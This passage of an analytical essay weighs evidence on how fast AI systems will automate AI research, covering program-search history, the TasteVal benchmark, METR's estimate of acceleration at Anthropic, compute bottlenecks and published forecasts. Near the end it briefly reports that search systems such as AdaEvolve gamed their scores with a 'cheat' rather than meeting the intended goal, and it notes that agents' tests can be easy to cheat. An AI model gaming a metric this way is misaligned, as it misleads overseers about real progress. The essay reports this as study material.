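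The first explanation accounts better for EURISKO, and the second for AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini. The experiments are good evidence that a search can improve its own searcher, but they give no evidence that s stays above g once the easy gains are gone. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence against acceleration, because hardly anyone has measured g. Researchers could measure it by saving the searcher at several stages and giving every version the same series of targets. Comparing different versions on one target would give s, and comparing one version's times on successive targets would give g. The DGM's control run, with its frozen editor, was a step towards measuring s.

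## What should forecasts of automated AI research take from this record?

After nearly forty years of program search, researchers use very few of the learning algorithms it has found. Lion is the clearest success. Swish is more widely used, but it is only one part of a model. A forecaster might infer from this record that automated AI research will be slow too.

This thin record is only weak evidence that automation will be slow, because it would probably look much the same if fast automation were on its way. Suppose a forecaster considers fast and slow automation equally likely, and gives a record this thin a 90 per cent chance of arising if automation will be slow and an 80 per cent chance if it will be fast. The probability of slow automation then rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. The two chances are close because most of these searches proposed programs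 almost at random, and random proposals would have failed just as often whatever language models could do in 2026.

People have not found many better learning algorithms either. Muon, a human-designed optimiser, was among the fastest in Wen and colleagues' comparison, but it was only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW on the largest models tested. Program search has therefore found few better algorithms partly because mature algorithms are hard for anyone to improve. AI systems will face the same difficulty, so it is a better reason to expect slow progress than the failures of random mutation.

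### What research agents do differently

A research agent is a language model with tools that let it carry out a project. It can read papers, form a hypothesis, choose an experiment, write the code and interpret the result. Reading papers adds to what the model learned in training, and writing whole programs lets the agent make several changes at once.

An agent also learns more from each test than evolution, which receives only a single score. The agent can read the training log and see, for example, that the error fell normally for an hour and then shot up, which suggests that the learning rate is too high. It can also skip a test if it can predict the outcome.

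An agent still has to train a model to find out whether a new learning algorithm works. Its tests can be noisy or easy to cheat, and a method that outperforms others on a small model may not do so on a large one. Forecasters can therefore still use what the older searches showed about testing candidates, though they can set aside most of what those searches showed about generating them.

### How well do agents choose experiments?

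*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. It uses eight unpublished tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out on one GPU. The model reads the results and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of GPU time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each task served as the baseline.

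The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The models' final scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date.

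The two trends can differ because scores rise slowly late in a project. Suppose the expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1 after 40, and a model is always 0.05 ahead. The model reaches 1 in half the time, so its multiplier is 2, but its score after 40 hours is only 5 per cent higher. A forecaster who extrapolates the three-month figure is therefore predicting how much compute agents will save, not how much better their results will be.

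Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the work was. They had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe with different settings.
- *Composed* submissions combine published parts in a new way.
- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one part.
- *Invented* submissions contain a part that does not exist in the literature.

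None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Composed and modified work became more common as the multiplier rose. The experts' submissions were 20 per cent tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified, so none of those was invented either. Forty hours on one chip, with a clear score to raise, may be a poor setting for invention. TasteVal is good evidence that agents can tune and combine methods efficiently, but it provides little evidence about whether they could invent one.

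Several details match the weaknesses of program search. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which makes it easier to mistake luck for progress. On four tasks, the researchers withheld the scoring method, as in real research, where nobody supplies a perfect measure of success. Without it, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

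Agents showed some ability to predict results. Models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. They have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the best accuracy that random variation allows. No blind search can make such forecasts, and their benefit grows with the resources each experiment takes.

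### Measurements inside the companies

The most direct evidence on the pace of research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

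Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Outsiders cannot check this share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

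The index measures the combined result of everything the company does, so it can't separate the effect of new methods from that of better engineering, more data or careful tuning. Most of its tasks also have clear answers.

Anthropic's own figure instead measures who does the work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general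 instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

A company could reach 26 per cent by automating only routine engineering, so the figure is weak evidence about invention. It is also hard to extrapolate. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass 90 per cent in late 2027. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work instead keep growing by the same factor, the share will reach about 92 per cent in February 2027.

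By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These code figures measure engineering, while the report's finding on acceleration, like METR's, covers the combined result of all the work.

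Only a month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). There, the term covers any use of AI to help design, train and debug its successors. The two statements are compatible if improvements are getting harder to find, because AI could then be doing much of the work just to keep progress at its old rate. Alternatively, the situation may have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

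Another kind of measurement tests public models on set tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated models' time horizons for METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a computer can check, so the trend mainly reflects progress in engineering and optimisation.

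METR also tested models' judgment by asking them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is closer to inventing a method than writing code is. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result covers only one type of task, but it is consistent with the absence of invented submissions in TasteVal.

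### Will a shortage of compute hold research back?

Researchers need compute to run their experiments, so a company with a million tireless AI researchers and the same number of chips might not progress much faster. How much faster depends on how easily labour can take the place of compute, for example by thinking longer before each experiment. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for the speed of research is

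speed = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is the amount of labour and K the amount of compute for experiments, both starting at 1. The two halves give labour and compute equal weight, which is an assumption. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(L × K). The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour grows and compute stays at 1.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
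|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and speed has a ceiling however much labour AI supplies. If it is 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Whether it is 0.5 or 0.8 makes little difference while labour is a few times larger than before, but a large difference once AI does nearly all the work.

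Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the middle case, σ = 1, to estimate the growth in labour implied by METR's finding. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must have been improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. At σ = 1, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

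Others have guessed quite different factors for how much faster labour must be to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5, and suggests that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic had earlier estimated around 40, roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing. Much of this disagreement is about σ. If doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, and the two inputs have equal weight, a factor of 5 implies a σ of about 1.5 and a factor of 40 implies about 0.6.

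The same reasoning applies to coding within each researcher's job. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considered Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the formula with σ = 1 gives √8, or 2.8 times the research output. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, researchers could at most have doubled their useful code, because even spending all their time on the non-coding work would only double that work. Either the bottleneck isn't strict, or much of the additional code is worth little. The estimate is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

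Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up with no acceleration in compute rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but not a bottleneck that takes effect later. This is right if METR's central estimate is correct, because with σ = 0.5 algorithms could never improve more than twice as fast, which is less than Cotra's calculation requires. But METR's figure of 1.4, with AI responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, would require algorithms to improve only about 1.5 or 1.6 times as fast. Three to five times the labour would achieve that even with σ = 0.5, though research would then be most of the way to its twofold ceiling.

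In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, labour and compute were substitutes. In another, which measured compute relative to the size of the leading models, they were complements. The choice of measure matters because a fixed stock of chips can run fewer full-size experiments as models grow. Their data end before agents could do much research.

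Davidson argued the same year that AI researchers could get around a bottleneck by running smaller experiments and making each one more efficient. The evidence on proxy tasks only partly supports this argument, because Muon stayed ahead of AdamW on larger models but lost most of its lead in one of the two studies described earlier.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Small experiments are least useful for finding algorithms whose advantage grows with compute. Suppose two designs are equally efficient in a small test, so a search that relies on that test would score them equally. If one design's efficiency relative to the other doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it will be eight times as efficient with 1,000 times as much compute and 64 times as efficient with a million times as much.

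Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the progress in AI had been of this kind. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and found that these explained less than a factor of 10. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Most of the gain they could account for came from replacing the LSTM, an older recurrent network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

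This makes the thin record of program search less surprising, since nearly all the searches used tiny models, where there was less to gain. It also counts against forecasts in which AI research accelerates on a fixed stock of chips, because some of the largest improvements would not appear until someone trained a bigger model. Davidson still considers this possible, though METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The objection is weaker if companies keep adding chips, as they have been.

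### Does fast progress need new learning algorithms?

Recent progress in AI has not needed many new learning algorithms. The leading models still learn by gradient descent and backpropagation. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mostly on benchmarks in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can therefore use reinforcement learning, a decades-old method, on a large scale. The strongest submissions in TasteVal also used no novel ideas. Better data, faster code, larger training runs and well-chosen settings can all improve a model without changing its learning algorithm.

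Over a longer period, inventions matter more. If a single change of architecture produced most of a decade's gain in efficiency, a forecast for the next decade depends heavily on whether AI systems can find another like it. But such a change need not count as "invented" in Jaffe and Sherburn's sense. The transformer mostly combined published parts, so a strict reading might class it as "modified" or even "composed". Agents already produce work in both classes, so the lack of "invented" submissions is weak evidence that they could not find the next transformer. A more serious obstacle is that someone would have to test the right combination on a model large enough to show its advantage.

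A short-term forecast should therefore give little weight to whether program search has discovered new principles of learning, and more to how quickly agents can test ordinary improvements and how many of those improvements still work in large models.

### How much should the forecasts move?

The forecasts published in November 2026 range from about a year to well over a decade. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

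The search record should push forecasts of automated AI research somewhat later. Research keeps accelerating only if each improvement speeds it up enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one, and the self-improving coding agents have not shown this beyond their early gains. But those experiments ran for weeks on a few benchmarks with the underlying model fixed, so they give no evidence about a company that can retrain its models and improve its data, hardware and software at once.

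When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time from TasteVal into a published forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better choice of experiments would be enough to sustain acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes the trend would be the same in large-scale research as on single-chip tasks with clean scores, and the failures of proxy tasks are a good reason to doubt this. Using the final scores, which showed no acceleration, would also give a less dramatic result.

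The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. The search record shows how much harder it is to test a learning algorithm than to check a proof, which is a reason to expect AI research to lag behind mathematics. But we can't tell from it whether the lag will be months or years, and Patel's date for AI research already allows for some delay.

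The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Slow, expensive tests and rising difficulty both fit this view. The failure of random mutation to find new algorithms does not support it, since agents no longer depend on random mutation. The search record also doesn't show how long it will take to automate jobs outside research. If METR's finding of a twofold speed-up holds, it should shift a forecast like Erdil's earlier by more than the whole history of program search shifts it later.

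In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan do not dispute that capabilities will continue to improve quickly. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine most of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Program search supports their view of this gap, because AdaEvolve's scheduling cheat and VAD-CFR's useless refinements both came from searches that raised a measurable score without achieving the intended goal. The experiments offer no evidence about how quickly organisations will change.

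In December 2026, investors were funding companies that specialise in algorithm discovery, such as Hiverge. This funding is evidence that investors expect valuable products. It isn't evidence that the companies will discover new learning algorithms, because the products' value could come entirely from faster code and better schedules for customers' existing systems.

METR's finding persuaded Davidson that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought. It only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating, which he thinks "could go either way". Even without continuing acceleration, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. The search record bears mainly on whether progress will keep accelerating. It gives little reason to doubt that agents will soon do most of the work, and somewhat more reason to doubt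 that each gain will make the next one come sooner.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the course of automated AI research, and recommends collecting better indicators. A very useful one, which nobody appears to publish, would be how often improvements that AI systems find in small experiments still work in a company's largest training runs. Companies could record this for human proposals as well. If AI systems' ideas held up as often as people's, the weaknesses that program search has shown in small-scale tests would be a poor reason to expect slow progress.
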